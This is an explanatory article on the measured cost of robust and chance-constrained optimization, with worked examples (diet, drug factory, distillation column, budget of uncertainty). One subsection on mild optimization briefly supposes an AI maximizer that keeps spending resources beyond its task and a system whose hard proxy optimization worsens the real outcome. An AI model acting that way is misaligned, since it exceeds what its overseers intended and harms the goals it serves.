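# The measured price of robustness in robust and chance-constrained optimization

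## Optimization with uncertain data and the cost of protecting against it

Robust optimization and chance-constrained optimization are two branches of mathematical optimization that deal with uncertain data. Solving an optimization problem means finding the best plan, such as the one with the lowest cost or highest profit, among those that satisfy a list of requirements. The numbers in those requirements are usually estimates, and the plan that is best for the estimates can break a requirement when the true numbers are slightly different. Both branches provide methods for finding plans that guard against this. Such plans usually cost more, or earn less, than the plan that is best for the estimates, and operations researchers call the difference the price of robustness.

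### A linear program and its data

The simplest setting is the linear program, in which the score and the requirements are all weighted sums of the quantities to choose. A classic case is the diet problem: find the cheapest mix of foods that supplies enough of each nutrient. Take a version with two foods, one nutrient and invented numbers. A serving of apples costs 1 and holds about 10 mg of vitamin C. A glass of juice costs 2.40 and holds exactly 20 mg. The eater needs 60 mg. With x₁ servings of apples and x₂ glasses of juice, the problem is:

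minimize x₁ + 2.4x₂

subject to 10x₁ + 20x₂ ≥ 60, with x₁ ≥ 0 and x₂ ≥ 0.

The first line is the objective and the second contains the constraints. The data are the prices, the vitamin contents and the requirement of 60. In the general form, "minimize cᵀx subject to Ax ≥ b", x is the list of quantities to choose. In the standard textbook, *Robust Optimization*, Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski (2009) separate the structure of such a program (how many variables and constraints it has) from its data (the numerical values in c, A and b). The nominal problem sets every uncertain number to its best estimate, and the nominal plan is its optimal solution. Here apples supply vitamin C at 0.10 per milligram and juice at 0.12, so the nominal plan is six servings of apples and no juice, at a cost of 6.

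Those six servings supply exactly 60 mg, so if a serving really holds 8 mg, the eater gets only 48 mg. Other linear programs have the same weakness. The optimum lies on the boundary of at least one constraint, because slack in every constraint would leave room to save money. Any error in the wrong direction, however small, then breaks that constraint.

How far a nominal plan violates a constraint when the data are slightly wrong depends on the constraint. Ben-Tal and colleagues examine PILOT4, a problem with 1,000 variables and 410 constraints from NETLIB, a public library of linear programs. Constraint 372 has coefficients such as −15.79081 and −84.644257, which look like measurements or forecasts and can hardly be accurate to seven digits. If they are accurate only to 0.1%, the nominal plan misses the constraint by about 450% of its right-hand side in the worst case. With independent random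 errors of the same size, the plan violates the constraint half the time, and the average violation is 125%. The violations are this large because the constraint's terms nearly cancel. Multiplying the published coefficients by the published plan gives one term of about +104,958 and others that total about −104,935, which leaves roughly the required 23.4. An error of 0.1% in the negative terms therefore changes the total by about 105, more than four times the requirement.

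PILOT4 was the worst case in the library, but errors of only 0.01% made the nominal plan violate some constraint by more than 50% in 13 of the 90 NETLIB problems that the textbook reports on.

### Protection against every value in a set

Robust optimization starts by replacing each best estimate with a range. The uncertainty set contains the data values a plan must be protected against. In the diet example, it could be every vitamin content of apples between 8 and 12 mg per serving. The robust counterpart is the problem of finding the best plan that satisfies the constraints for every value in the uncertainty set. If the objective is uncertain too, the best plan is the one whose worst objective value over the set is best.

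Ben-Tal and colleagues state the assumptions behind this definition. The planner fixes all the quantities before the true data appear, is responsible for the consequences only when the data fall inside the uncertainty set, and cannot tolerate any constraint violation there. Each assumption can be disputed in a given application. For instance, a planner who can adjust later needs less protection now.

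In the example the robust counterpart seems to contain infinitely many constraints, one for each vitamin content between 8 and 12. They collapse into one. Since nobody eats a negative number of apples, the lowest content is always the worst, and a plan that works at 8 mg works at every higher value:

8x₁ + 20x₂ ≥ 60.

On a graph with apples on the horizontal axis and juice on the vertical, the nominal constraint permits every plan on or above the line from (6, 0) to (0, 3). The protected constraint permits every plan on or above the line from (7.5, 0) to (0, 3). Protection removes the thin triangle between the two lines, and the nominal plan is at one of its corners. Every remaining plan also satisfies the nominal constraint, so the best of them costs at least as much as the nominal plan, and any extra cost is the price of robustness.

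The robust plan in this case is three glasses of juice and no apples, at a cost of 7.20, because a guaranteed milligram now costs 0.125 from apples and 0.12 from juice. The price of robustness is 1.20, or 20% of the nominal cost. Padding the nominal plan to get the same guarantee would take 7.5 servings of apples and cost 7.50. Solving the robust counterpart gives a cheaper plan that uses juice instead, which is one reason to solve it rather than add a margin by hand.

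The 20% figure comes from invented numbers and a wide range. For errors of 0.1%, Ben-Tal and colleagues report that robust plans cost less than 1% more than nominal ones in all the NETLIB problems, including PILOT4. A larger uncertainty set can rule out more plans, so the price either stays the same or rises. The textbook *Parallel Optimization* (2026) works through a diet problem in which the vitamin C content of apples varies with their quality. A weight in the objective sets how much cost the planner accepts in exchange for a smaller error in vitamin intake, and the robust diet is "somewhat more expensive" than the ordinary one.

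### Protection up to a stated probability

A planner may be willing to fail occasionally. A chance constraint is a requirement that a constraint hold with probability at least 1 − ε, where ε is the permitted violation probability. For the diet, with a₁ standing for the uncertain vitamin content of apples, it reads

Prob(a₁x₁ + 20x₂ ≥ 60) ≥ 1 − ε.

Unlike the uncertainty set, the chance constraint requires a probability distribution. Suppose every content between 8 and 12 mg is equally likely. The content then exceeds 8.4 mg with probability 0.9, so for ε = 0.10 the planner can replace a₁ with 8.4 and solve an ordinary linear program.

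| Protection | Apple content the plan relies on | Cheapest plan | Cost | Probability of a shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (nominal plan) | 10 mg | 6 servings of apples | 6.00 | 50% |
| Chance constraint, ε = 0.25 | 9 mg | 6.67 servings of apples | 6.67 | 25% |
| Chance constraint, ε = 0.10 | 8.4 mg | 7.14 servings of apples | 7.14 | 10% |
| Every value in the set | 8 mg | 3 glasses of juice | 7.20 | 0% |

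Reducing the risk from 50% to 10% adds 1.14 to the cost, while removing the last 10% adds only 0.06 because the availability of juice limits the cost of protection. Without juice, the last step would add 0.36. The price of robustness therefore depends on the planner's alternatives as well as on how uncertain the data are.

Ben-Tal and colleagues grant that chance constraints can be the less wasteful method, but they attach three conditions. The data must really be random, the planner must know the distribution at least roughly, and a probabilistic guarantee must mean something to the people who bear the risk. A call centre that serves thousands of customers a day can sensibly promise that only a small fraction will wait too long, but such a guarantee is less meaningful to a person who depends on a pension fund, because that person faces the risk only once. A problem like PILOT4 fails the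 first condition, they argue, because its coefficients have definite but unknown values.

The diet has one random coefficient, so the chance constraint reduced to a simple substitution. With many random coefficients, even checking whether a given plan satisfies a chance constraint is often computationally hard, so planners commonly use a safe approximation, a tractable constraint that implies the chance constraint and is usually stricter.

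Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis (2008), in *Theory and applications of Robust Optimization*, compared probabilistic and robust protection on one problem. An investor divides money among ten risky assets and cash, and wants a high expected return with a low probability of losing money. Using 300 months of past returns, they solved the exact probabilistic problem at eight levels of return, which took about 5.2 hours on a laptop of the time. They also solved 600 robust versions, with uncertainty sets of three shapes and 200 sizes each, in under ten minutes altogether. The exact plans did better on the original data, but against two of the three shapes they reduced the probability of loss by at most around 2–3%. When the researchers changed each past return by a random factor of up to 2%, at least one robust method beat the exact plan at each level of return. This was a single random trial, although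 they describe its outcome as typical, and faster computers have since made the difference in running time less important. The result on changed data matters more here because it shows that a plan can be exactly optimal for one probability distribution and still lose its advantage when that distribution is slightly wrong.

### From heating oil to a "price of robustness"

Chance constraints came first, out of dissatisfaction with worst-case planning. In the 1950s Abraham Charnes, William Cooper and Gifford Symonds were building a model for scheduling Standard Oil of New Jersey's manufacture, storage and distribution of heating oil, for which demand varied with the weather. Charnes, Cooper and colleagues (1972), in *Selected Recent Developments in Chance-Constrained Programming*, recall that the team began with a game against nature, in which the planner prepares for the most damaging weather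 the model allows. The solution treated the weather as an opponent with "clairvoyant malevolence", which seemed wrong for weather. This approach also clashed with the company's record. Standard Oil's policy was to meet all demand, but it had failed to do so several times, and some possible winters would have exceeded its resources whatever it did. The team therefore wanted a way to express a policy that would almost always hold.

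Charnes and Cooper presented the method in *Chance-Constrained Programming* (1959) as a general tool for planning over time under uncertainty. Their *Deterministic Equivalents for Optimizing and Satisficing under Chance Constraints* (1963) gave conditions under which a planner can convert a chance-constrained problem into one without random elements, as substituting 8.4 mg does for the diet problem.

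Worst-case planning returned in 1973, when A. L. Soyster published a technical note on "inexact" linear programming. His model protects a plan against all the uncertain coefficients taking their worst values at once. The protected problem is still a linear program, so it is easy to solve, but the protection is severe. If a constraint has fifty uncertain coefficients with independent errors, all fifty will almost never take their worst values together, yet the plan gives up objective value as if they would.

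In the late 1990s Aharon Ben-Tal and Arkadi Nemirovski, and separately Laurent El Ghaoui with several co-authors, revived the subject with uncertainty sets of other shapes. For example, an ellipsoid around the best estimates leaves out the corners where every coefficient is extreme. The resulting problems are harder to solve than linear programs, but new convex optimization algorithms called interior point methods had made them practical. Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim then developed a less conservative approach that keeps the problem linear. It uses a budget of uncertainty (Γ) to limit how many coefficients in a constraint may take their worst values at once. Their 2004 paper, *The Price of Robustness*, gave the loss its usual name.

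By default, the price of robustness means the objective value that a protected plan gives up relative to the nominal optimum. Engineers still use the term in much this sense. Schwientek, Teichert and colleagues (2025), in *On Computing and Pricing of Adjustable Robust Chemical Process Designs*, define it as the performance that a robust design loses if the nominal values turn out to be correct. A chemical plant has several objectives, so they calculate a separate loss for each.

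### Optimizing less hard on purpose

Some researchers in AI safety want to give up objective value for a related reason. Mild optimization means designing an AI system to pursue its objective only to a limited degree instead of maximizing it. Taylor (2016) describes the goal as systems that "don't optimize more than they have to". *Mild optimization*, an explainer on the AI Alignment Forum, gives the example of a system tasked with painting one car pink. A mild optimizer paints the car and stops, while a maximizer keeps spending resources to raise the probability that at least one car is pink from 0.999 to 0.9999, with no natural stopping point. Setting a target that counts as good enough does not guarantee mild behavior, since an extreme plan also meets the target and may be the first one the system finds. Other proposals restrict how the system chooses its actions. A quantilizer, for instance,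 samples from the top fraction q of a trusted base distribution of actions, ranked by estimated utility.

Designers have reason to distrust the objective they give an AI system, because it is usually only a proxy for what they want. A proxy that tracks the real goal in ordinary situations may diverge from it in extreme ones. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarizes theoretical results on when this happens. If very large errors in the proxy are sufficiently more common than very large gains in the goal, optimizing the proxy harder eventually stops helping and, in the worst case, makes the real outcome worse. A system that optimizes less hard would then score lower on the proxy but do better on the real goal. The nominal plan for PILOT4 has a similar defect, since its objective value is excellent but the plan would probably fail.

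How much performance does an AI system lose if it is made to optimize less hard? Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists several methods for limiting optimization and notes that, with one exception, developers had not tested them in frontier systems. It calls for more experiments on the trade-off between safety and performance. Robust planning, by contrast, has decades of calculated and measured losses, which would be useful if they applied to AI systems.

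There is some reason to hope so. In both cases, a search pushes a plan to the point where small errors in the problem description do the most damage, and the remedy gives up some of the score on paper. The main reason for doubt is that the designer of an AI system usually has no bounds on the gap between the proxy and the goal. A planner who solves a robust counterpart has already bounded the error in each coefficient by choosing an uncertainty set, and the price of robustness follows from those bounds.

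## Choosing what a robust plan is compared with

The robust diet costs 20% more than the nominal one, but that figure doesn't account for how often the nominal diet falls short of its requirements. In some comparisons that include such failures, a robust plan is cheaper than the nominal one.

### A drug factory with two raw materials

Ben-Tal and Nemirovski work through a production problem in *Robust linear Optimization*, a chapter of the manual for the optimization software MOSEK. A company makes a drug from an active agent, which it extracts from either of two raw materials. A kilogram of RawI costs $100 and contains 0.01 g of the agent, while a kilogram of RawII costs $199.90 and contains 0.02 g. A thousand packs of the drug need 0.5 g of the agent, cost $700 to make and sell for $6,200. The company can spend $100,000. The full problem also has a second drug and limits on storage, labor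 and equipment, but none of these changes the results below.

RawII is slightly cheaper per gram of agent ($9,995 against $10,000), so the nominal plan is to buy 438.8 kg of it and make 17,552 packs. This would earn $8,820 if the nominal data were exact.

In reality the agent content varies, by up to 0.5% for RawI and 2% for RawII. The robust plan for those ranges is to buy 877.7 kg of RawI and make 17,467 packs, which earns $8,295 whatever the actual contents are. By the default definition, the price of robustness is therefore $525, or 6.0%. About $48 of this comes from paying more per gram of agent, and the other $477 from buying enough material for the lowest possible content.

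What does the nominal plan earn when the content varies? Ben-Tal and Nemirovski assume that each material's content is at the top or the bottom of its range with equal probability, and that the company simply makes fewer packs if the agent runs out. When RawII is poor, the sums are:

- agent: 438.789 × 0.0196 = 8.600 g, enough for 17,200.5 packs
- revenue: 17.2005 × 6,200 = 106,643
- raw material: 438.789 × 199.90 = 87,714
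- operating cost: 17.2005 × 700 = 12,040
- profit: 106,643 − 87,714 − 12,040 = 6,889

When RawII is rich, the profit is still 8,820, because the company has spent its whole budget and cannot process the surplus agent. The average profit is 7,854. The manual gives 6,929 for the bad case and 7,843 for the average, but neither figure follows from its own data. The two figures are also inconsistent with each other, since the midpoint of 8,820 and 6,929 is about 7,875.

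A planner with perfect information would learn both contents before buying and then choose the better material and the right amount. If the two contents vary independently, the four cases below are equally likely.

| RawI | RawII | Nominal plan | Robust plan | Perfect information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| poor | poor | 6,889 | 8,295 | 8,295 |
| rich | poor | 6,889 | 8,295 | 9,249 |
| poor | rich | 8,820 | 8,295 | 10,724 |
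| rich | rich | 8,820 | 8,295 | 10,724 |
| Average | | 7,854 | 8,295 | 9,748 |

The last column comes from spending the full budget on the better material. With rich RawII, for example, a thousand packs cost 0.5 × 199.90 / 0.0204 + 700 = $5,599.50, so $100,000 pays for 17,859 packs, which sell for $110,724.

### Four measures and their results

Let v(x, u) be the profit of plan x when the data turn out to be u, after subtracting the cost of any repair. N is the nominal plan, R is the robust plan, û is the best estimate of the data, and v*(u) is the most that a planner who knew u in advance could earn. E is the average over the possible data. For a problem stated in costs, the order of each subtraction is reversed.

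| Measure | Formula | Drug factory |
|---|---|---|
| Loss under nominal data | v(N, û) − v(R, û) | 525 lost |
| Rise in guaranteed worst-case value | min v(R, u) − min v(N, u) | 1,406 gained |
| Difference in average realized performance | E v(R, u) − E v(N, u) | about 440 gained |
| Average gap to perfect information | E [v*(u) − v(R, u)] | about 1,450 (nominal plan: about 1,890) |

So the same plan is 6.0% worse than the nominal plan if the estimates are exact, but about 5.6% better on average and about 20% better in the worst case.

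Gorissen, Yanıkoğlu and den Hertog (2015), in *A Practical Guide to Robust Optimization*, call the difference in averages the "actual price of robustness", which is negative when the robust plan does better. The average gap to perfect information is the "price of uncertainty", the most that a company should pay for better forecasts. A factory that uses the robust plan could therefore spend up to about $1,450 on testing both materials before it buys. These names are not standard. Gorissen and colleagues point out that a 2004 paper by Ben-Tal and co-authors used "price of robustness" for the gap to perfect information.

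The largest gap to perfect information, rather than the average one, gives the maximum regret. Goerigk and Schöbel (2015), in *Algorithm Engineering in Robust Optimization*, describe a branch of the field that chooses plans by minimizing it:

minimize over x the largest value of v*(u) − v(x, u).

Here the nominal plan has a slightly lower maximum regret than the robust plan. Its maximum is 2,360, reached when RawI is rich and RawII is poor. The robust plan's is 2,429, reached when RawII is rich and the company has bought none of it.

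Goerigk and Schöbel also mention a "robustness gap", which compares the profit the robust plan guarantees with the profit a planner with perfect information would earn in the worst case. In the factory both are 8,295, so the gap is zero. This follows from a result of Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, who proved that under certain conditions the gap is always zero if the errors in different constraints are unrelated. A planner who knew the data in advance could do no better than the robust plan when the data are at their worst, so the robust plan gives up profit only when the data are better than that.

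The difference in averages depends on how the contents vary within the same range. If RawII's content is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.0196 and 0.0204 g/kg, instead of always at one end, the average shortfall is half as large. The nominal plan then earns about 8,337 on average, 0.5% more than the robust plan. Gorissen and colleagues advise checking simulation results against other distributions for this reason.

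The result also depends on what the company may do after delivery. If it buys 437.7 kg of RawII, about 1 kg less than in the nominal plan, it keeps enough money to process the extra agent when a delivery contains more than expected. By raising or lowering output to match the agent content, it would then earn about 8,798 on average, more than with the robust plan, but still only 6,872 in the bad case.

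The better measure for a planner depends partly on how often the plan will run. Gorissen and colleagues argue that the average is appropriate for a plan carried out many times, and that the worst case may matter more for a plan carried out once, such as the treatment of a single patient. Some studies report both. *InFlow* (2026), a study of seasonal energy storage, ran several operating policies through the same 3,000 simulated years. The most cautious policy cost 4.6% more than the risk-neutral one on average, but 11.2% less when averaged over the worst tenth of years. A milder policy cost only 0.2% more on average and 4.2% less over the worst tenth. In a second simulation, with dry seasons worse than the model assumed, the extra average cost of caution disappeared.

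A problem may also have several robust plans with practically the same guarantee. In one example in *An Adaptive Three-Stage Algorithm For Solving Adjustable Min-Max-Regret Problems* (2024), two ways of choosing a robust plan gave worst-case costs within 0.001 of each other (both about 616.96), but one plan had a considerably lower nominal cost and maximum regret. The measured price can then depend on which plan the software returns. Gorissen and colleagues describe a remedy by Iancu and Trichakis, which first finds the best guarantee and then chooses the plan with the best nominal value among those that keep it.

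### Failures that the usual ratio leaves out

According to Goerigk and Schöbel, the most widely used measure is a ratio:

(worst-case value of the robust plan) / (nominal value of the nominal plan).

For the factory it is 8,295 / 8,820 = 0.94. *Probabilistic Modeling versus Robust Optimization* (2026), a tutorial on humanitarian logistics, still defines the price in essentially this way.

The top and bottom of the ratio refer to different situations. This doesn't matter in the factory example, where the robust plan earns 8,295 in every case, but it matters when the objective itself is uncertain. In an example from the MOSEK manual, an investor divides $1 among 300 assets, and the assets with higher expected returns are also riskier. The nominal plan puts everything into the asset with the highest expected return, which should turn $1 into $2.00. The robust plan spreads the money and has a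 protected value of $1.34, so the usual ratio shows a loss of 33%. In 10,000 simulations, the nominal plan averaged $1.99 and the robust plan $1.70, a loss of 15%. The 33% figure is larger because it compares the nominal plan in an ordinary year with the robust plan in an exceptionally bad one. Gorissen and colleagues advise against using the measure for uncertain objectives for this reason.

The factory has the opposite problem, because its uncertain numbers appear only in the constraint that requires enough agent for the planned packs. The objective multiplies planned purchases and planned packs by known prices, so the nominal plan scores 8,820 even when the company cannot make that many packs. The usual measure therefore includes the robust plan's extra spending on material but not the nominal plan's losses from shortfalls. Gorissen and colleagues state that the usual price and the difference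 in averages are equal when only the constraints are uncertain, which is true as long as a violation costs nothing. Once a shortfall reduces sales, the factory's loss of 525 from choosing the robust plan becomes an average gain of 440.

Goerigk and Schöbel call the usual measure "rather pessimistic" about robustness, since the nominal plan will not necessarily meet nominal conditions, and they conclude that no "golden rule" exists for a fair evaluation. If a nominal plan fails with probability p and a failure costs c on average, its expected loss is p × c. A robust plan with a fixed profit is better on average when the profit it gives up under nominal data is less than p × c. In the factory, p is 0.5 and the robust plan gives up 525, so the two plans break even when a failure costs 1,050. Under the manual's repair rule a failure costs 1,931, so the robust plan is better on average.

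Making fewer packs is an easy repair. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski warn that most problems have no such obvious fix, and that planners would sometimes have to rebuild the nominal plan completely. If a nominal plan is infeasible and cannot be repaired, it has no realized cost to compare with the robust plan's. Using its nominal cost anyway credits it with a low cost it cannot achieve, while treating its cost as infinite makes any robust plan look worthwhile, however expensive.

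One option is to exclude violations from the price and report them alongside it. Gorissen and colleagues suggest reporting the probability of a violation, as well as the average, worst value and standard deviation of the violations that occur.

Another approach is to specify a repair and add its cost. *An uncertainty model for positive-valued parameters with application to robust optimization* (2026) does this for a power-purchasing problem. The procedure rescales each plan until it satisfies the constraint with the actual data, then changes the amount of purchased power so that supply meets demand. After these repairs, the robust plans cost over 1.1% less than the nominal plan. This is evidence of lower cost more than of greater safety, because the average maximum violation rate before repair was only slightly lower for the robust plans (below 40.5%) than for the nominal plan (42.3%).

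Repair costs can also dominate the comparison. In *Adaptive Robust Optimisation for Frequency-Constrained Market Clearing Problem* (2026), an electricity market sets a schedule a day ahead and pays for emergency changes in real time. At all but the lowest level of uncertainty, the nominal schedule cost 37–76% more in total than the robust one in the worst case, and its emergency costs were two to five times as high. On a day that matches the forecast, the nominal schedule should be cheaper because it minimizes the day-ahead cost.

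### Pricing a distillation column

Schwientek and colleagues evaluate both designs with nominal data to avoid comparing two different situations. Their case study is a distillation column that separates methanol from methyl formate. Before construction, engineers must fix its size, including the diameter, the number of stages and the areas of two heat exchangers. They can adjust the reflux ratio (how much condensed product returns to the column) and the heat supply during operation. Three quantities are uncertain: the load, from 60% to 120% of its nominal value; the share of methyl formate in the feed, from 78% to 82%; and a factor for how the two liquids interact, within 10% of its nominal value. Combining the low, middle and high values of each gives 27 cases, and adding the nominal case brings the total to 28.

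The column has two costs, investment and operation, so there is a whole curve of best designs instead of a single optimum. The researchers calculate the price in four steps:

1. Find a robust design and its worst-case costs over all the scenarios.
2. Keep the design, set the uncertain quantities to their nominal values, and re-optimize the operation. This usually lowers the costs.
3. Continue in the direction of that improvement until reaching the curve of best nominal designs.
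4. Subtract the costs at that point from the costs in step 2. The difference is the price.

The second step matters because nobody would run the column with worst-case settings on a normal day. Operating settings do not change the investment, so the price is the extra operating cost compared with a nominal column that needs the same investment.

For expensive columns this price is zero. The paper scales each cost so that the highest value on the nominal curve is 1. The robust design with the highest investment has an operating cost of 0.902 under nominal data, which equals the lowest nominal value. Its worst-case operating cost is 0.945, so the usual ratio would have given it a price of about 5%. Cheaper columns have a positive price because better operation cannot fully make up for a design that is not ideal in the nominal case. The cheapest robust column also needs about 14% more investment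 than the cheapest nominal one (0.387 against 0.339).

The researchers then tested five nominal designs in all 28 scenarios. Even with re-optimized operating settings, each design failed to meet the purity requirements and equipment limits in 7 to 15 of them. In another 2 to 10 scenarios, the column worked but at a higher cost. The 28 scenarios form a grid and have no probabilities attached, so 15 failures out of 28 does not mean that the column would fail 54% of the time. The failures do show that even a zero price can understate the case for the robust design, because the price leaves out the scenarios in which the nominal column of similar cost fails.

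### What a published price has to state

A percentage is usable only if the reader knows what it is a percentage of. The factory's loss of $525 is 6.0% of profit but only 0.5% of revenue. In *A Robust Optimization Framework for Energy System Capacity Expansion* (2026), the price is the extra fixed investment that protects a power system against line outages, and the benefit is the reduction in average variable cost. Average variable cost fell by 4.4% and 7.0% in two sets of outages and rose slightly in a third. Subtracting the percentage change in one kind of cost from that in the other would be meaningless, since fixed and variable costs have different totals.

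The baseline can also include some protection. *Robust Procurement Planning for Community Choice Aggregators* (2026), a study of local bodies that buy electricity for residents, compares each portfolio's cost with the same portfolio's cost when the budget of uncertainty is zero. Portfolios chosen for stronger protection have higher baseline costs and show smaller percentage increases. A reader who saw only the percentages could conclude that the most protected portfolios were the cheapest.

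A report of the price of robustness should also give the size of the uncertainty, for each uncertain quantity if possible. If RawI's content could vary by 1% instead of 0.5%, the factory's price of robustness would rise from 6.0% to 11.4%. Widening RawII's range from 2% to 20% would not change the price, because the robust plan uses no RawII.

Researchers should state whether they ignore a plan's constraint violations, count them separately or repair them, and at what cost. If they ignore violations, the factory's robust plan is 6.0% worse than the nominal plan. With the manual's repair rule and two-point distribution, the robust plan is 5.6% better on average.

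## Setting the protection level with a budget of uncertainty

The drug factory had only two raw materials, so it made sense to prepare for the lowest agent content of each. With hundreds of uncertain numbers, preparing for the worst value of every one is usually excessive. Bertsimas and Sim's budget of uncertainty lets the planner choose less protection and relates that choice to a probability of failure.

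### The reserve in a protected constraint

Suppose a van carries 100 parcels labeled 10 kg each, and each label can be wrong by up to 1 kg in either direction. The load could weigh 100 kg more than the labels indicate, so Soyster's worst-case model would keep 100 kg of capacity free. With a budget of uncertainty of Γ = 25, the planner keeps only 25 kg free, which is enough if 25 parcels are each 1 kg too heavy or if all 100 are each 0.25 kg too heavy.

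In general, take a constraint a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ ≤ b, in which each coefficient aⱼ has a best estimate āⱼ and can differ from it by at most dⱼ. The protected constraint is

ā₁x₁ + … + āₙxₙ + β(x, Γ) ≤ b,

where β(x, Γ) is a reserve equal to the sum of the Γ largest terms dⱼ|xⱼ|. If Γ is 24.3, the reserve is the 24 largest terms plus 0.3 of the next one. Setting Γ to 0 gives the nominal constraint, and setting it to n gives Soyster's.

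To see why the largest terms are enough, let sⱼ be the fraction of its maximum deviation that coefficient j uses. The worst case maximizes the sum of dⱼ|xⱼ|sⱼ, where each fraction is between 0 and 1 and the fractions add up to at most Γ. This sum is linear in the fractions, so it is largest when the whole budget goes to the terms with the largest dⱼ|xⱼ|. Shao (2026) writes out the proof in *A Certifying MCKP Framework for Γ-Robust Discrete Pricing* for a seller who must keep a minimum profit margin even if demand for up to Γ products differs from the forecast.

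### Keeping the problem linear

The largest terms depend on the plan, so the reserve is itself a small maximization problem inside a constraint, and ordinary solvers cannot handle that directly. Linear programming duality replaces it with a minimization problem that has the same value:

β(x, Γ) = the minimum of Γp + q₁ + … + qₙ

subject to p + qⱼ ≥ dⱼ|xⱼ|, p ≥ 0 and qⱼ ≥ 0 for every j.

The variable p is a threshold, and qⱼ is the amount by which term j exceeds it. With terms of 5, 3, 2 and 1 and Γ = 2, the reserve should be the sum of the two largest, 5 + 3 = 8. A threshold of 3 leaves an excess of 2 for the largest term and none for the others, so the formula gives 2 × 3 + 2 = 8, and no other permitted choice of p and q gives less.

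The planner can therefore write the protected constraint as

ā₁x₁ + … + āₙxₙ + Γp + q₁ + … + qₙ ≤ b

and let the solver choose p and the q's together with the plan. If any permitted values satisfy this constraint, the true reserve fits too, because it is never larger than Γp + q₁ + … + qₙ. Two linear constraints, −yⱼ ≤ xⱼ ≤ yⱼ, take care of the absolute values, with yⱼ in place of |xⱼ|. The result is a somewhat larger linear program.

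The method also works when decisions must be whole numbers. In the seller's problem, which allows only certain prices, Shao tries zero and every possible deviation as the threshold. Each threshold gives a knapsack problem without uncertainty, and the best of the solutions to these problems is the robust optimum.

### From a budget to a probability

Bertsimas and Sim assume that the coefficients stay within their ranges and vary independently and symmetrically around their estimates. The planner doesn't need to know anything else about the distributions. Under these assumptions, a plan that satisfies the protected constraint violates the real one with probability at most exp(−Γ²/2n).

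The proof has three steps. Let ηⱼ be the actual deviation as a fraction of dⱼ, with positive values for deviations that hurt.

1. The constraint can fail only if the sum of dⱼ|xⱼ|ηⱼ exceeds the reserve. For a whole number Γ, the reserve is the sum of the Γ largest terms. Let r be the smallest of these.
2. Moving the Γ largest terms to one side and dividing by r shows that a failure requires γ₁η₁ + … + γₙηₙ > Γ. The weight γⱼ is 1 for the terms in the reserve and dⱼ|xⱼ|/r, which is at most 1, for the rest.
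3. For any θ > 0, Markov's inequality limits the probability of this event to exp(−θΓ) times the product of the averages of exp(θγⱼηⱼ). Symmetry keeps each average below exp(θ²/2), so the bound is exp(−θΓ + nθ²/2). It is lowest at θ = Γ/n, which gives exp(−Γ²/2n).

The plan x has dropped out of the result, so a planner can choose Γ before solving anything.

A tighter bound comes from the least favorable symmetric distribution, in which every coefficient is at one end of its range or the other, like a coin flip. With ν = (Γ + n)/2 and μ as the fractional part of ν, the probability of a violation is at most

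B(n, Γ) = 2⁻ⁿ [(1 − μ)C(n, ⌊ν⌋) + the sum of C(n, l) for all l from ⌊ν⌋ + 1 to n],

where C(n, l) is the number of ways to choose l items from n. For large n this is close to 1 − Φ((Γ − 1)/√n), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| Uncertain coefficients (n) | Γ for a violation probability below 1%, binomial bound | Share of n | Γ from exp(−Γ²/2n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 100% | 5 |
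| 10 | 8.2 | 82% | 9.6 |
| 100 | 24.3 | 24% | 30.3 |
| 200 | 33.9 | 17% | 42.9 |
| 2,000 | 105 | 5% | 135.7 |

The required Γ grows like √n because independent errors partly cancel. The worst possible total of n errors grows in proportion to n, but the standard deviation of the total grows only in proportion to √n, and about 2.3 standard deviations are enough for 99% protection. Five coefficients are too few for this to help. If each error is equally likely to take its best or worst value, all five take their worst values with probability 1/32, or 3.1%, so a plan that doesn't cover this case cannot guarantee a violation probability of at most 1%.

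For most distributions the bound is very cautious. If each parcel's error is equally likely to be anywhere within its range, a van with 24.3 kg to spare is overweight about 0.001% of the time, compared with the bound of 1%. But the bound applies to one constraint at a time, so a plan with 50 constraints, each protected to 1%, could have up to a 50% chance of violating at least one.

### Comparison with an ellipsoid

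With Ben-Tal and Nemirovski's ellipsoidal set, the reserve is Ω√(d₁²x₁² + … + dₙ²xₙ²), and under the same assumptions the violation probability is at most exp(−Ω²/2). Bounding this probability at 1% requires Ω = 3.03, so the van needs a reserve of 30.3 kg, the same as with the exponential bound for Γ.

The two methods differ when the deviations are unequal. Suppose ten of the parcels can be wrong by 5 kg and the other ninety by 0.5 kg. Full protection would take 95 kg. For a 1% bound, the ellipsoid takes 50.1 kg and the budget takes 57.2 kg (ten terms of 5 kg and 14.3 terms of 0.5 kg). The budget takes more because it covers all ten large errors in full before any small ones.

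The ellipsoid does worse when one error dominates. If one parcel's weight can be off by 50 kg and the rest are exact, the ellipsoid reserves 152 kg for an error that can't exceed 50 kg. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski avoid this by combining the ellipsoid with the individual ranges. The square root also turns a linear program into a conic one, which is harder to solve, particularly when decisions must be whole numbers. Bertsimas and Sim therefore accept a somewhat larger reserve in some problems to keep them linear.

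### The price of one more unit of protection

Raising Γ by one unit increases the reserve by p, the threshold from the linear formulation. Let λ be the constraint's shadow price, the objective value gained from one more unit of capacity. For a maximization problem, the derivative of the best objective value with respect to Γ is −λp. If the van earns $2 per kilogram and the next largest error is 1 kg, one more unit of Γ costs $2.

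The formula applies to small changes in Γ, and it requires the linear program to have a unique solution near the current Γ. Since solvers return both λ and p, the planner can compute the marginal price without solving the problem again.

The protection gained from each additional unit of Γ varies much more than the price of robustness for that unit. With 200 coefficients, raising Γ by one unit lowers the bound on the probability of constraint violation by about 2.8 percentage points when Γ is near 1, but by only 0.11 points when Γ is near 37. Even if every unit of Γ worsens the objective by the same amount, lowering the bound by one percentage point worsens it about 25 times as much at the higher level.

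### A knapsack and a portfolio

Bertsimas and Sim tested the method on a knapsack problem, in which the planner chooses from 200 items to get the highest total value within a weight limit. Each weight could differ from its nominal value by up to 10%. The nominal plan was worth 5,592, and full protection reduced this by 5.5%. A budget of about 36.8, which limits the probability of an overweight knapsack to 0.57%, reduced the nominal plan's value by only 1.54%.

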